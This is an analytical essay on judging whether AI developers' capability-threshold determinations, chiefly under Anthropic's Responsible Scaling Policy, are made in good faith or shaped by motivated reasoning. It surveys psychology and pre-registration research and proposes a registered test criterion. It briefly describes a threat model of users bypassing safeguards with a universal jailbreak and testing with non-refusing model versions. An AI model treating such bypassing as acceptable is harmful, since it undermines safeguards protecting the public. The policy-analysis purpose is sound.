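# Distinguishing good-faith AI risk threshold judgments from motivated rationalization

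## Threshold judgments in AI safety frameworks

An AI safety framework is a published policy in which a developer of advanced AI systems sets out the dangerous capabilities it watches for and the safeguards it will apply if a model acquires them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a similar policy. The frameworks cover catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or one that speeds up AI research so much that people lose control of the process.

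AI safety frameworks rely mainly on if-then commitments. If a model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability, called a capability threshold, the developer must strengthen its safeguards or hold the model back until it can. This lets a company commit to handling future risks without slowing down before they arise. It also makes the commitment depend heavily on the judgment of whether a particular model has crossed the threshold. The company that built the model usually makes that judgment, and deciding that the model has crossed means delay, expense or both. Outsiders see the decision but only part of the evidence, so they have to work out whether the company judged honestly or rationalized the convenient answer.

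### One determination from start to finish

Anthropic's assessment of biological weapons risk is an example of a threshold determination, a decision about whether a model has crossed a threshold. The company starts with a threat model, an account of who might do harm and how. In this case, it focused on people with fairly modest resources and expertise. It worried less about theft of the model than about large numbers of users bypassing its safeguards with a universal jailbreak, a technique that works across many kinds of request.

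The company derives a threshold from its threat model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets the threshold at AI systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential and to use them. No instrument measures "significantly", so somebody has to decide where the line lies between a little help, such as saving a biology graduate a week of reading, and a lot, such as coaching the same graduate through every failed experiment. They then have to decide what to infer about success in a laboratory from a score on a written biology test.

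Testing has not settled much about how much biological risk AI models pose. In explaining the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly and easily. The company can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model is low, but passing those tests is not a strong argument that the risk is high either. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity". It also supported a large wet-lab trial, a study of real laboratory work, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

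Under Anthropic's current policy, in-house experts assess the risk and draft a report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination. In May 2025, Anthropic was not certain whether its new model, Claude Opus 4, had passed the biological threshold, so it released the model with the stricter safeguards as a precaution. These safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), include classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen what users type and what the model writes), access controls for trusted users who need exemptions, continual attempts by testers to break the defences, and security measures against theft of the model.

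Even a numerical threshold requires considerable judgment. Anthropic also has a threshold for automated research and development, which can be met in two ways. Either its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly largely because of automation. In the company's example of doubling, the computing power behind a model and the efficiency of the algorithms each triple in an ordinary year, so "effective" scale grows ninefold. At double that rate, two years of growth would occur in one, increasing effective scale about 81-fold (9 × 9).

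The arithmetic is clear enough, but the baseline is the pace Anthropic would expect without significant AI help, which nobody can observe directly once AI is helping. Anthropic also had trouble with an earlier version of this threshold. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 fell below that version, but conceded that ruling out the threshold took assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

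### From the first policy to the version in force

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Anthropic defined the nearer levels in detail and deliberately left the later ones mostly blank. The company hoped the policy would force its own staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launch, and that competitors would copy it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. California, New York and the European Union have since started to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for catastrophic risk.

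Anthropic's policy became less specific as the company used it. In October 2024 the company stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It argued that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. The central promise remained in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which committed the company not to train or release potentially catastrophic models without measures that kept the risk acceptably low.

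Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that unconditional promise. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. Its main reason is a collective action problem, in which the developers with the weakest protections set the pace if one careful developer pauses and the others continue. It also cited the ambiguity of its thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and the possibility that a single company might be unable to build the safeguards needed at higher levels. One such safeguard is protecting a model against the most capable state hackers, which the research institute RAND considers not currently possible.

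Anthropic still commits to delaying in two cases. If it has or will soon have a model past the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can show strong safety measures and its own fall short of theirs. Both commitments depend on information about competitors, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether they apply. It says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases.

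In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, gave the rewritten policy a qualified welcome. It preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company will not keep, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. That seems a fair reading. A promise that nobody intends to keep is a poor safeguard, but it gives outsiders something to hold the company to, and the conditional version gives them less.

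Four smaller revisions followed between April and July 2026. Version 3.4, effective from 8 July, is still in force, as Anthropic's policy page, updated on 2 December 2026, lists nothing newer. The company has already had to apply it to a hard case, which Zinner (2026) examines in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* by comparing two documents that Anthropic issued a day apart in November. In the system card (the report on a model's tests and safety findings) for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the automated-research threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. In a securities filing dated the next day, the company announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns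 where the company's research is heading.

Later that month, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause applied only to releases. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, still rejected a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable.

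### What a company may mean by "not crossed"

When a company announces that a model has not crossed a threshold, it may be doing any of four things, and the announcement can read the same in every case.

A threshold judgment may be an honest one made under uncertainty. It is in good faith if the people making it believe it and reached it by a process that would have led them to the unwelcome answer if the evidence had supported it. Belief alone is not enough, because people can sincerely believe a conclusion that no test result would have changed.

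In motivated reasoning, the wish for a conclusion affects which evidence people look for and how strictly they test it. For example, a team might look for flaws in a test after a worrying score but report a reassuring score without the same scrutiny. Everyone involved may be sincere, and the bias is stronger when concluding that a model has crossed a threshold would have heavier consequences.

Strategic misreporting is different because the people responsible do not believe what they announce. They think the model has crossed the threshold, or that the evidence is inconclusive, but they say the model is below the threshold.

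The company may also be applying a rule that it has openly revised. A model that might have crossed the old threshold can then be accurately described as not having crossed the new one. Anthropic openly narrowed its automated-research threshold in July 2026, and the introduction to its *Risk Report* (2026) lists recent changes to the policy. Critics may think a new rule is too lax, but they can see what changed and argue about it.

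Soft defection means escaping a commitment by reinterpreting its conditions instead of openly breaking or revising it. Motivated reasoning counts as soft defection when a company's wish to release a model biases its interpretation of the threshold, even if nobody notices. Misreporting counts when the company defends its judgment with an interpretation it does not accept. In both cases the commitment formally remains in place, but the company reads a phrase such as "significantly help" so narrowly that no model could ever meet it. Inventing test results is too serious to call soft defection. Honest errors and breaches that the company admits are not soft defection either. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability.

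Openly revising a commitment is not soft defection either, but openness can be a matter of degree. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to define the next safety level's evaluations before developing models at the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published as Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025, accused the company of abandoning its early commitment on ASL-4. Anthropic's version-history page did not highlight the change, as the article noted in a later clarification, but a marked-up copy of the policy linked from that page discussed it. The changelog in the current policy also records the decision, under March 2025. On that evidence, the company revised its rule rather than merely reinterpreting it, but in a way that only people who compare documents were likely to notice.

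### Why being right or wrong does not settle the matter

Checking whether a determination turns out to be correct is a poor test of good faith. An evaluator who is honestly 80% confident that a model is below a threshold should expect to be wrong in one out of five such cases, and those errors are not evidence of dishonesty.

The dispute over Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how close a threshold judgment can be. Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up by less than the factor of two that its threshold requires. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, checked this work using an unredacted report and other private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According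 to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures and thought that the public version understated the acceleration. Yet most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not crossed". If better data showed that Anthropic was wrong, informed outsiders with much less to gain would have made the same mistake. Their agreement is evidence against bad faith in the conclusion, though it does not excuse how the public version presented the figures.

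A correct threshold judgment also does little to prove good faith. Suppose a company releases ten models, eight of which are actually below the threshold. If it announced "not crossed" every time without reading the test results, it would be right eight times, and an honest evaluator with imperfect tests might do no better. The direction of the errors would be more revealing than their number, since the careless company's mistakes would all favour release. But outsiders seldom learn which judgments were correct. The absence of a catastrophe does not show that a model was below the threshold, because the safeguards may have worked or nobody may have tried to misuse it.

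It therefore makes sense to assess the reasoning separately from the answer, as METR did with Anthropic's previous risk report. That report, from February 2026, concluded that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. A badly supported conclusion can still be true, and a weak argument can come from haste or poor data as easily as from motivated reasoning.

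Good faith depends on how the company would have acted on different evidence, which nobody can observe directly. Outsiders, board members and employees have to infer it from six signs. The first two are whether the company fixed its criteria before it saw the results and whether it has applied them consistently from one release to the next. The third is how it treats inconclusive results, which shows its default when tests don't settle the question. The fourth is its record of dissent, if it keeps one, showing who disagreed with a determination, why, and how the company answered them. The fifth is whether anyone without a stake in the release can block or reverse it. The sixth is the company's willingness to act against its own interests, which it demonstrates only when it accepts an unfavorable answer.

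## How incentives bend sincere judgments

Psychological research indicates that wanting a particular conclusion can bias every stage of people's reasoning without their noticing. Outsiders therefore have good reason not to rely on people's own assurances that they made a threshold determination honestly, even though most would probably be sincere.

### From a wish to a conclusion

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), a review of several decades of experiments, gives the standard account of this process. It distinguishes people who want an accurate conclusion, whatever it turns out to be, from people who want a particular one. Both may think hard, but the first group uses the beliefs and methods they consider most appropriate, while the second uses those most likely to produce the conclusion they want.

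The bias starts with what people look for. In one experiment, Kunda and two colleagues led some participants to see introversion as desirable and others to see extraversion that way. When the participants then recalled episodes from their own lives, those led to value introversion recalled introverted memories first, and recalled more of them. They didn't need to invent anything, because most people have behaved both ways at some time.

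People also interpret vague terms to suit themselves. Kunda describes research in which people were more likely to rate themselves above average on traits with several possible meanings than on traits with one clear meaning. The effect shrank when they had to use a specific definition. A threshold that depends on whether a model can "significantly help" someone build a weapon leaves similar room for interpretation.

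The wish then affects how strictly people test the evidence. In *How We Know What Isn't So* (1991), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich wrote that people ask "can I believe it?" about a welcome claim and accept a little supporting evidence, but ask "must I believe it?" about an unwelcome one and reject it over a single flaw. Almost every test of an AI model has a flaw that people could use to reject an unwelcome result.

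What people want to be true affects when they stop looking for evidence. In *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), Peter Ditto and David Lopez had students test their saliva for a made-up enzyme deficiency. The test strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Students who thought an unchanged strip meant they had the deficiency took longer to accept the result than students who thought it meant they were healthy, and more of them repeated the test.

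Stopping at a convenient result can make a team much more likely to reach the wrong conclusion, even when each test is fair. Suppose a model has crossed a threshold, and each independent round of testing has a 20% chance of wrongly suggesting that it hasn't. A team that runs three rounds and goes with the majority will be wrong about 10% of the time. If it instead stops at the first reassuring result but tests again after a worrying one, up to three rounds in all, it will be wrong about 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³), though its members might well think of the extra rounds as diligence.

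According to Kunda, people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer. In one experiment, participants who had endorsed a law restricting free speech became less opposed to it, but they still opposed it. Motivated reasoning should therefore matter most when the evidence is ambiguous, as it often is for biological weapons and automated research. A model that had plainly crossed a threshold would be much harder to explain away. People still keep what Kunda calls an "illusion of objectivity". They don't realise that they have used only part of what they know, or that they might have justified the opposite conclusion if they had had a different goal.

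Critics in the 1970s thought psychologists could explain these findings without referring to wishes. People who expect to succeed, for example, may reasonably blame an unexpected failure on bad luck. The same objection applies to AI companies. A team that has found ten models in a row to be below a threshold can legitimately expect the same of the eleventh, and look for a mistake if a test puts it above. To separate the effects of wishes and expectations, researchers have to randomly assign who has an interest in the outcome and see what changes.

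### Experiments on self-serving judgment

In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein (1997) reviewed bargaining experiments they had run with colleagues, based on a real Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000 after an accident. Pairs of participants read the same 27 pages of testimony, and both knew they had the same information. They privately predicted what the judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy, and then tried to negotiate a settlement. Delay cost both of them money, and if they failed to agree, the judge's award applied.

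The researchers randomly assigned participants to be plaintiffs or defendants, but varied when they learned their roles. Among pairs who learned their roles before reading the evidence, the plaintiffs' predictions were on average about $18,600 higher than the defendants', and 28% of pairs failed to settle. Among pairs who learned them afterward, the gap was about $6,900, and 6% failed to settle. Both groups had the same interests when they made their predictions, so the main difference was whether they had those interests in mind while reading.

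A company's evaluators are in a similar position. They also have to estimate a fact from a lot of ambiguous material, and before they see any results, they nearly always know which answer the company would prefer.

Warning participants about the bias did not make them more likely to settle. Those who read an explanation of it expected their opponents to be biased, but not themselves. However, when participants listed the weaknesses in their own case, the share of negotiations that failed fell from 35% to 4%.

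Babcock and Loewenstein also found the bias among experienced negotiators. They asked teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which nearby districts were comparable to their own, since both sides used such comparisons to argue about pay. Average salaries were about $700 higher in the districts the unions listed than in those the boards listed, and strikes were more common where the two lists differed more. Anthropic faces a similar choice when it decides what pace of progress to treat as normal before checking whether AI has doubled it.

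More information may even increase bias. Leigh Thompson and George Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, studied mock negotiations in which a failure to agree led to a costly strike. Strikes lasted longer when the two sides' ideas of a fair outcome were more biased. In a second experiment, giving negotiators background information about the dispute increased the bias, presumably because each side had more facts to choose from. A long risk report is therefore little protection against motivated reasoning.

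People can also protect a convenient belief by not checking whether it is true. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang asked participants to choose between $6 for themselves with $1 for a stranger, and $5 each. Of the 19 participants who could see these amounts, 14 (74%) chose the equal split. Others saw only their own payments. For half of them, the stranger's payments were the same as before. For the rest, they were swapped, so taking $6 also gave the stranger more. Participants could click a button to find out which version they had, for free, but 14 out of 32 (44%) did not. Of the 16 who had the original payments, only 6 (38%) chose the equal split.

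Later experiments have supported the finding, but with a smaller effect. In *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), Linh Vu and colleagues combined experiments with more than 6,500 participants. About 40% avoided learning how their choice would affect others, and generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone had the information, compared with a drop of 36 points in the original experiment. An AI company can similarly avoid finding out what a model can do by postponing an expensive trial or making only a modest effort to draw out the model's abilities.

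Most of these participants were students playing for small sums, and none of them were assessing AI models. AI companies employ specialists whose colleagues check their work, which may help. Kunda reports that people who expect to justify their judgments to others often reason more carefully, but only if they know this before they see the evidence. In one study, however, people who expected to explain themselves gave more weight to irrelevant details. AI companies also have far more at stake than a few dollars, and their evidence is at least as ambiguous as a file of court testimony, so it would be surprising if incentives did not affect their staff's judgments too.

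### Pressure inside Anthropic

Holden Karnofsky has described feeling this pressure at Anthropic. He worked with METR on the original idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the development of version 3.0 of its policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay published alongside that version in February 2026, he recalled "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities" and similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track.

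The pressure came from the old policy's higher thresholds, which staff generally understood to require protecting models against theft by state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought their models had a reasonable chance of crossing those thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in time without pausing, possibly for years. Declaring a threshold crossed could therefore have badly damaged the company. Karnofsky also thought it would do the public little good, because competitors would carry on.

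Despite the pressure, Karnofsky wrote, "I don't think we have actually made unreasonable calls." When a critic suggested that the pressure cast doubt on Anthropic's ability to govern itself, he answered that he had meant psychological pressure, such as people's ordinary reluctance to admit mistakes, not pressure from executives. That distinction offers some reassurance about strategic misreporting, where a manager might tell staff what to conclude, but much less about motivated reasoning, which can happen without instructions.

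His account of the pressure deserves considerable weight, since companies rarely admit such things and he was well placed to notice. But he is not a neutral witness, because he had argued for the new policy for about a year and the pressure was one of his main reasons. He is also married to Anthropic's president, which gives him an interest in people believing the reassuring half of his testimony. He did not say which determinations had come under pressure, so outsiders would find it hard to check either half.

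Karnofsky argues more broadly that severe self-imposed consequences corrupt risk assessment. The old policy required whatever would keep risk low, whether or not the company could achieve it. The evidence then turned out to be ambiguous, so the decision depended on judgment. He argues that when people think a requirement is unreasonable, they tend to satisfy its letter and neglect its purpose. He contrasts such requirements with the ASL-3 protections against jailbreaks, which were ambitious but achievable. Anthropic's precautionary use of ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 fits his argument, although one case can't establish it.

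A simple calculation shows how a severe consequence could distort a judgment. Let *p* be the probability that a model has crossed a threshold, *C* the loss from a false alarm and *L* the loss from missing a real crossing. Someone trying to minimise expected losses should raise the alarm when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *L*). If the two losses are equal, they should raise it when *p* is above 50%. If the loss from a false alarm is nine times as large, they should raise it only when *p* is above 90%. *C* has no bearing on whether the model has crossed the threshold, but an evaluator who dreads a long pause may start to demand 90% certainty while sincerely believing that they are only judging whether it has.

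### Whether dropping the pause made assessment more honest

Anthropic based its official case for version 3.0 mainly on the collective action problem among developers. Karnofsky put more emphasis on flaws in the old policy's design, including its effect on risk assessment.

GovAI compared three options for Anthropic. The company could have kept its promise to pause and honoured it, which would have meant falling behind and, in its own view, losing its ability to do safety research. It could have kept the promise and relied on an escape clause, which allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was crossing the same threshold without equivalent ones. GovAI thought this would tempt Anthropic to argue that its own models added little to the overall risk, even if they added a lot. Or it could have dropped the promise openly, explained why and introduced other measures. GovAI preferred this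 third option, partly because it already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

Dropping the promise does not remove the temptation that GovAI saw in the escape clause. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can still justify going ahead by arguing that its models add little to the risk competitors already cause, although the board then has to approve the risk report. Anthropic also had options between a pause of several years and no binding consequence. GovAI suggested that it could require the board's approval before deploying any model above a certain level of capability. Evaluators would have much less reason to avoid an unwelcome finding if it led to a board decision instead of a long pause.

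Critics replied that removing the consequence also removes the commitment. Aysja, a commenter on Karnofsky's essay, argued that Anthropic had responded to pressure to misrepresent risk by committing to even less. Aysja also argued that the conflict between safety and commercial success would grow as models became more powerful, and that the company would now be free to release very dangerous ones.

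In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argued that no court would have made Anthropic pause, so it was held to its promise by knowing that people would be angry if it broke it. Karnofsky had complained that people treated the policy as too binding, but Mowshowitz thought the policy was supposed to work that way. He also quoted Chris Painter of METR, who was concerned that without clear thresholds, danger could increase gradually with no single moment that set off an alarm.

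In a second post, Mowshowitz questioned whether the new policy would reduce self-deception. The policy recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that the risks are under control, but Anthropic judges the strength of its own argument, and people can usually convince themselves of something if it matters enough to them. Still, he accepted one of Karnofsky's main claims, that a risk report is more likely to be honest and complete if it cannot block a release.

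Much of the disagreement depends on whether Anthropic would have kept the old promise. Karnofsky did not believe any leading AI company would pause for long on its own because of such a policy. If he was right, the promise distorted the company's assessments and provided little protection. If Anthropic would have paused, even for a few months, it gave up a real safeguard in exchange for more candid reports. Nobody can settle this now, because the company dropped the promise before it had to keep it.

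Anthropic's conduct since then is weak evidence for Karnofsky's argument. In the November 2026 securities filing, the company announced that it had met the automated-research threshold, which is the kind of admission one would expect if the argument is right. But AI progress had also accelerated, and companies that mislead investors can face legal penalties, so Anthropic might have been just as frank under the old policy.

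Karnofsky probably has the better argument on the narrow question of honesty, since people find it easier to admit something when the consequences for them are milder. For the same reason, an admission now reveals less about the company's good faith. Anthropic could once have shown that it would accept an answer that required major sacrifices. Under the new policy, saying that a threshold has been "crossed" often requires less, so a company could say it without being willing to give up much.

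### What sincerity is worth as evidence

Karnofsky's statement that Anthropic made no unreasonable calls is probably sincere. Sincerity is weak evidence against motivated reasoning, though much better evidence against strategic misreporting. Suppose 95% of evaluators who had reasoned well would say the same about their own work, and so would 90% of those with a bias they could not see. An outsider who initially thought the reasoning was 50% likely to be sound should then raise that probability only to about 51%.

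Motivated reasoning can also produce a persuasive report. If Kunda is right, people who want a particular conclusion try to build a case that would convince a neutral observer, and skilled researchers will often succeed. Their report presents the evidence they found for the conclusion, but it may leave out which tests they considered and never ran, or how many times they repeated a test before accepting the result.

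Outsiders and board members therefore need to examine how the company reached its determination. The experiments suggest checking whether the people who interpreted the results knew what the company stood to lose from each answer, like the bargainers who learned their roles early, whether they knew from the start that they would have to defend their reasoning, and whether anyone made them list the weaknesses in their own case. The working records can also reveal uneven standards. If a team repeated four worrying tests and no reassuring ones, it may have had good technical reasons, but it should have to give them, even if its members are sure they were being objective.

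## Criteria written down before the tests are run

A company that decides what a test result means after seeing it can usually find a convenient interpretation. Pre-registration removes much of that freedom. Before testing a model, the evaluators write down which tests they will run, what score would count as crossing the threshold and how they will reach a decision. They then date the document and store it where they cannot alter it.

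Suppose a company asks 300 novices to attempt a difficult laboratory task, half of them with a model's help. Thirty of the 150 with the model succeed, compared with 15 of the 150 without it. The company can accurately report either that the model raised the success rate by only 10 percentage points or that it doubled the rate. It can also choose whether to count people who dropped out as failures, and whether to compare the model with no AI or with its predecessor's score in an earlier trial. These three choices allow eight analyses, and a team that hopes to release the model may sincerely prefer one that looks reassuring. If the team had written down a single analysis beforehand, it would have to report that one or explain why it hadn't.

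A dated record also helps outsiders check whether the company set its cut-off before the test or fitted it to the result. Without one, a published report looks much the same either way.

### Evidence from medicine and psychology

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large heart disease trials of drugs and dietary supplements, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered in advance. Investigators had registered all 25 of the trials published in 2000 or later on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, before publication. Registration required them to declare a primary outcome, the main measure by which they would judge the treatment. Treatments showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome in 17 of the earlier trials (57%) but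 in only 2 of the later ones (8%).

Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than their main one. If the investigators had been free to choose their main measure at the end, almost half of them might have reported a success.

Registration may not explain the whole drop. Kaplan and Irvin checked whether later trials faced tougher comparisons and found that about the same share used a placebo in both periods. But ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had taken a larger part in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin accept that their study cannot establish the cause. Twelve of the later trials received their first funding before Congress passed the 1997 law that created the registry, so many investigators probably registered partway through.

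Psychologists have found an equally large difference with a stricter procedure. In a registered report, reviewers assess the plan for a study, and the journal decides whether to publish the study, before anyone knows the results. Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Part of that gap probably exists because journals often reject ordinary papers with disappointing results but cannot reject registered reports for that reason. The gap therefore probably overstates how much writing a plan changes researchers' conclusions.

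Plans that nobody reviews in advance have a weaker record of preventing biased reporting. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) matched 193 pre-registered studies, excluding registered reports, with 193 similar studies that had no registration. The share of positive results was almost identical, at 69% and 68%. The pre-registered studies did have larger samples, with a median of 216 participants against 116, and their researchers more often calculated beforehand how many participants they needed. Researchers chose whether to register, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Even so, the result gives little reason to think that depositing a plan is enough to prevent biased reporting.

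One likely reason is that researchers depart from their plans and nobody stops them. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015 against the outcomes their investigators had specified beforehand. They found discrepancies in 58 (87%). Investigators had correctly reported 76% of their primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones, and had added 365 new outcomes without declaring them. The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two of the five journals rejected every one.

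In a companion paper, also titled *COMPare* (2019), the same team analysed replies from 20 groups of investigators. Some thought it was enough to fix the outcomes before unblinding the data, even if the trial had already started. Some cited protocols that the public could not read. In one blood pressure trial, the investigators had registered different lists of outcomes in February and July 2015, and neither matched their June protocol. Other investigators argued that readers should trust them to decide what to report.

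AI companies have more reason than most medical researchers to want a particular answer, and they can publish their results without going through a journal. The medical evidence suggests that a company's plan would be much more useful if somebody outside the company read it before the tests and compared it with the report afterwards. The comparison need not take long, since Goldacre and colleagues needed between one and seven hours per trial.

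### Turning "significantly help" into a registered criterion

Pre-registering Anthropic's "significantly help" threshold for biological and chemical weapons requires first turning it into an operational criterion, meaning a named test, a cut-off score and a rule for deciding. The table shows a possible register entry for the biological half. The numbers are invented, and a real company would have to defend each one it chose.

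| Element | Register entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Complete a laboratory project with a harmless microbe in eight weeks. Outside specialists confirm that it requires skills similar to those a weapon-maker would need. |
| Participants | 300 people with an undergraduate science degree and no relevant laboratory experience, split at random into two equal groups. |
| Comparison group | One group uses the model. The other uses only search engines and other tools that existed in 2021. |
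| Cut-off | A success rate 15 percentage points higher with the model. Dropouts count as failures. |
| Effort to draw out abilities | A version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests, with the best available software tools, after specialists have spent 400 hours improving its performance. |
| Decision rule | "Crossed" if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference is above 15 points. "Not crossed" if the whole interval is below 15. |
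| Unclear result | If the interval includes 15, the company applies the stricter safeguards while it gathers more evidence. |
| Date | 1 March, four weeks before the first test of any version of this model. |
| Place of deposit | A public register run by an outside body, with the full plan going to an independent evaluator. |

With the rule registered, the result from the earlier example can be interpreted in only one way. The difference was 10 points, but with 150 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of true differences compatible with the data) runs from about 2 to 18. That range includes 15, so the company has to apply the stricter safeguards. Without a registered rule, it could have announced that the model was below the threshold because 10 is less than 15.

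The company should base the cut-off on its threat model. If one novice in ten succeeds without AI, an increase of 15 percentage points means one in four succeeds with it. The company should explain why it thinks that increase would make a catastrophe significantly more likely, and why an increase of 5 points would not. People will disagree, but they can argue about this before anyone knows which cut-off would allow a release.

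The choice of comparison group alone can decide whether a model reaches a threshold. Suppose 10% of novices succeed without AI, and three successive models raise this to 18%, 26% and 34%. A company that compares each model with its predecessor will find gains of only 8 points and never reach a 15-point cut-off, while one that compares each model with no AI will reach it with the second model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) avoids this problem by using the tools available in 2021 as its baseline for novices. Anthropic does not name a baseline for its novice threshold, although for novel weapons it suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

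The entry on effort matters because a model can look weak when testers haven't tried hard enough. OpenAI tests with the most capable settings, a version that rarely refuses, and the best available scaffolds (programs that let a model use tools and work through a task in steps). It treats any single attempt as a lower bound on what the model can do. Recording the number of hours in advance makes it harder for a team to stop early because it likes the low scores.

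Companies will not want to publish every detail of a test for biological weapons skills, because the details could be dangerous and a model might learn the answers in training. They can still prove when they wrote the plan by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. The code reveals practically nothing about the contents, but changing one word of the file produces a different code. An evaluator who later receives the plan can check that its code matches the published one. But a company could deposit five plans and reveal only the most convenient one, much as the blood pressure trial ended up with several lists of outcomes. The register should therefore allow only one current plan for each model and keep every earlier version visible.

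### How current frameworks compare

The AI industry accepts the general case for deciding in advance. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warned in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that without predefined thresholds, safety decisions "may become more ad hoc". It also conceded that it was still an open question how to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. The leading companies have mostly defined their thresholds in words and left themselves room to decide what evidence would meet them.

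OpenAI comes closest to the template for biological risk. It uses automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores it has set beforehand as signs that a model may have reached a dangerous level. But it does not publish those scores in the framework, and it makes the final determination by "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". If a model scores below the thresholds, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, may conclude that it lacks the capability. If the model scores above them, the group is not obliged to conclude that it has the capability and can ask for more research instead.

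Discretion can also count against release. OpenAI relied on expert assessments as well as test results when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out its highest level of cybersecurity risk for a model called Astra. The following month, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level. OpenAI also announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework.

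Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives the company more discretion. It describes "alert thresholds" that should warn Google when a model may soon reach a critical level, but it gives no numbers, and an alert threshold may depend on expert opinion as well as test scores. When a model sets off an alert, Google investigates, and if it decides the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it may change the alert threshold. This can be reasonable for an early warning, which is supposed to go off before there is any danger. But it also allows Google to change a threshold because a model has reached it, which pre-registration should prevent. Outsiders would need to see the old threshold, the score and the reasons for the change to judge whether Google had acted fairly.

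Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. But its threshold for automated research has a numerical cut-off. Progress must be twice as fast as expected, and also twice as fast as the fastest pace the company has observed without significant AI help over at least three generations of models. The alternative test is whether AI could replace the company's researchers at "competitive costs", which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five.

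This shows that Anthropic can be specific, but a cut-off is only one part of a criterion. Anthropic has not specified in the policy which measure of progress it will use, how it will estimate the pace without AI, or what it will do if its estimates fall on both sides of two. METR calculated 1.97 for the August 2026 risk report, so a small change of method could have moved the result to the other side of the cut-off. Registering a formula beforehand would have settled which estimate counted, though it would not have made the estimate more accurate.

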